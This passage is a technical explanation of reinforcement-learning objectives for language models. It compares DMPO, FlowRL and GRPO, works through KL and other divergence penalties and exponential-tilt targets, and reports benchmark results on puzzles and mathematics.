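Their rewards range from 0 to about 1.1, so a temperature of 1 gives a nearly flat target. If one response in a group of eight is perfect and the other seven are worthless but correctly formatted, the perfect one gets 28% of the probability and each of the others gets 10%. Rescaling the rewards to run from 0 to 110 would put nearly all the probability on the perfect response. Like the original tilt, this target depends on r/β, but it leaves out the reference model.

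DMPO has the same length problem as FlowRL because it uses the average log-probability per token. Li and colleagues state that if the penalty reached zero, the policy would sample responses in proportion to exp(reward/temperature). With per-token averages, that would be true only of one-token responses. If two 400-token responses had rewards that differed by 1, zero penalty at a temperature of 1 would make the higher-reward response e⁴⁰⁰ times as likely as the other, instead of e times.

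The team tested DMPO on puzzles with many valid solutions of different quality, such as finding a short route through a set of cities. They scored each valid solution relative to a conventional algorithm's solution and gave invalid ones zero. On picture-based puzzles, DMPO averaged 43.1%, GRPO 38.4% and FlowRL 38.9%. The matching term without the GRPO objective averaged 38.5%, so the improvement came from the combination. On mathematics problems, DMPO solved 44.5% and GRPO 42.5%. These scores measure quality and don't establish that the policy kept more kinds of solution, since a model that always gave the same excellent route would also score well. DMPO's outputs had lower entropy than GRPO's, which the team interprets as confident reasoning with structured diversity.

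*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) instead replaces the KL penalty, KL(policy, π_ref), with a divergence that is large when the policy stops producing what the initial model produced, such as KL(π_ref, policy) or Jensen-Shannon. The paper compares this to rehearsal, in which a learner keeps practising old material. Training can draw the rehearsal samples from the initial model alone, so it doesn't have to keep that model running alongside the policy. In tests on mathematics and database queries, with Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, the method beat GRPO on both single and repeated attempts. The paper also reports that the method prevented models from losing skills outside the training tasks.

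GX-Chen and colleagues warn against reading such a penalty as forward-KL matching. The penalty, KL(π_ref, policy), measures how well the policy covers the reference model, including its wrong answers. Forward-KL matching measures how well the policy covers a target that takes the reward into account. Adding the penalty to a reward makes the optimum the reciprocal target from their analysis, whereas the optimum of forward-KL matching to a tilt is the tilt itself.

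The exponential tilt can differ greatly from the best policy under a KL(π_ref, policy) penalty. Suppose the reference model passes 10% of the time, a pass scores 1 and β is 0.1. The exponential tilt passes 99.96% of the time, and so would a policy that matched it under either direction of KL. With KL(π_ref, policy) as the penalty, the best policy passes 91% of the time, or 95.5% if a pass scores 2 instead.
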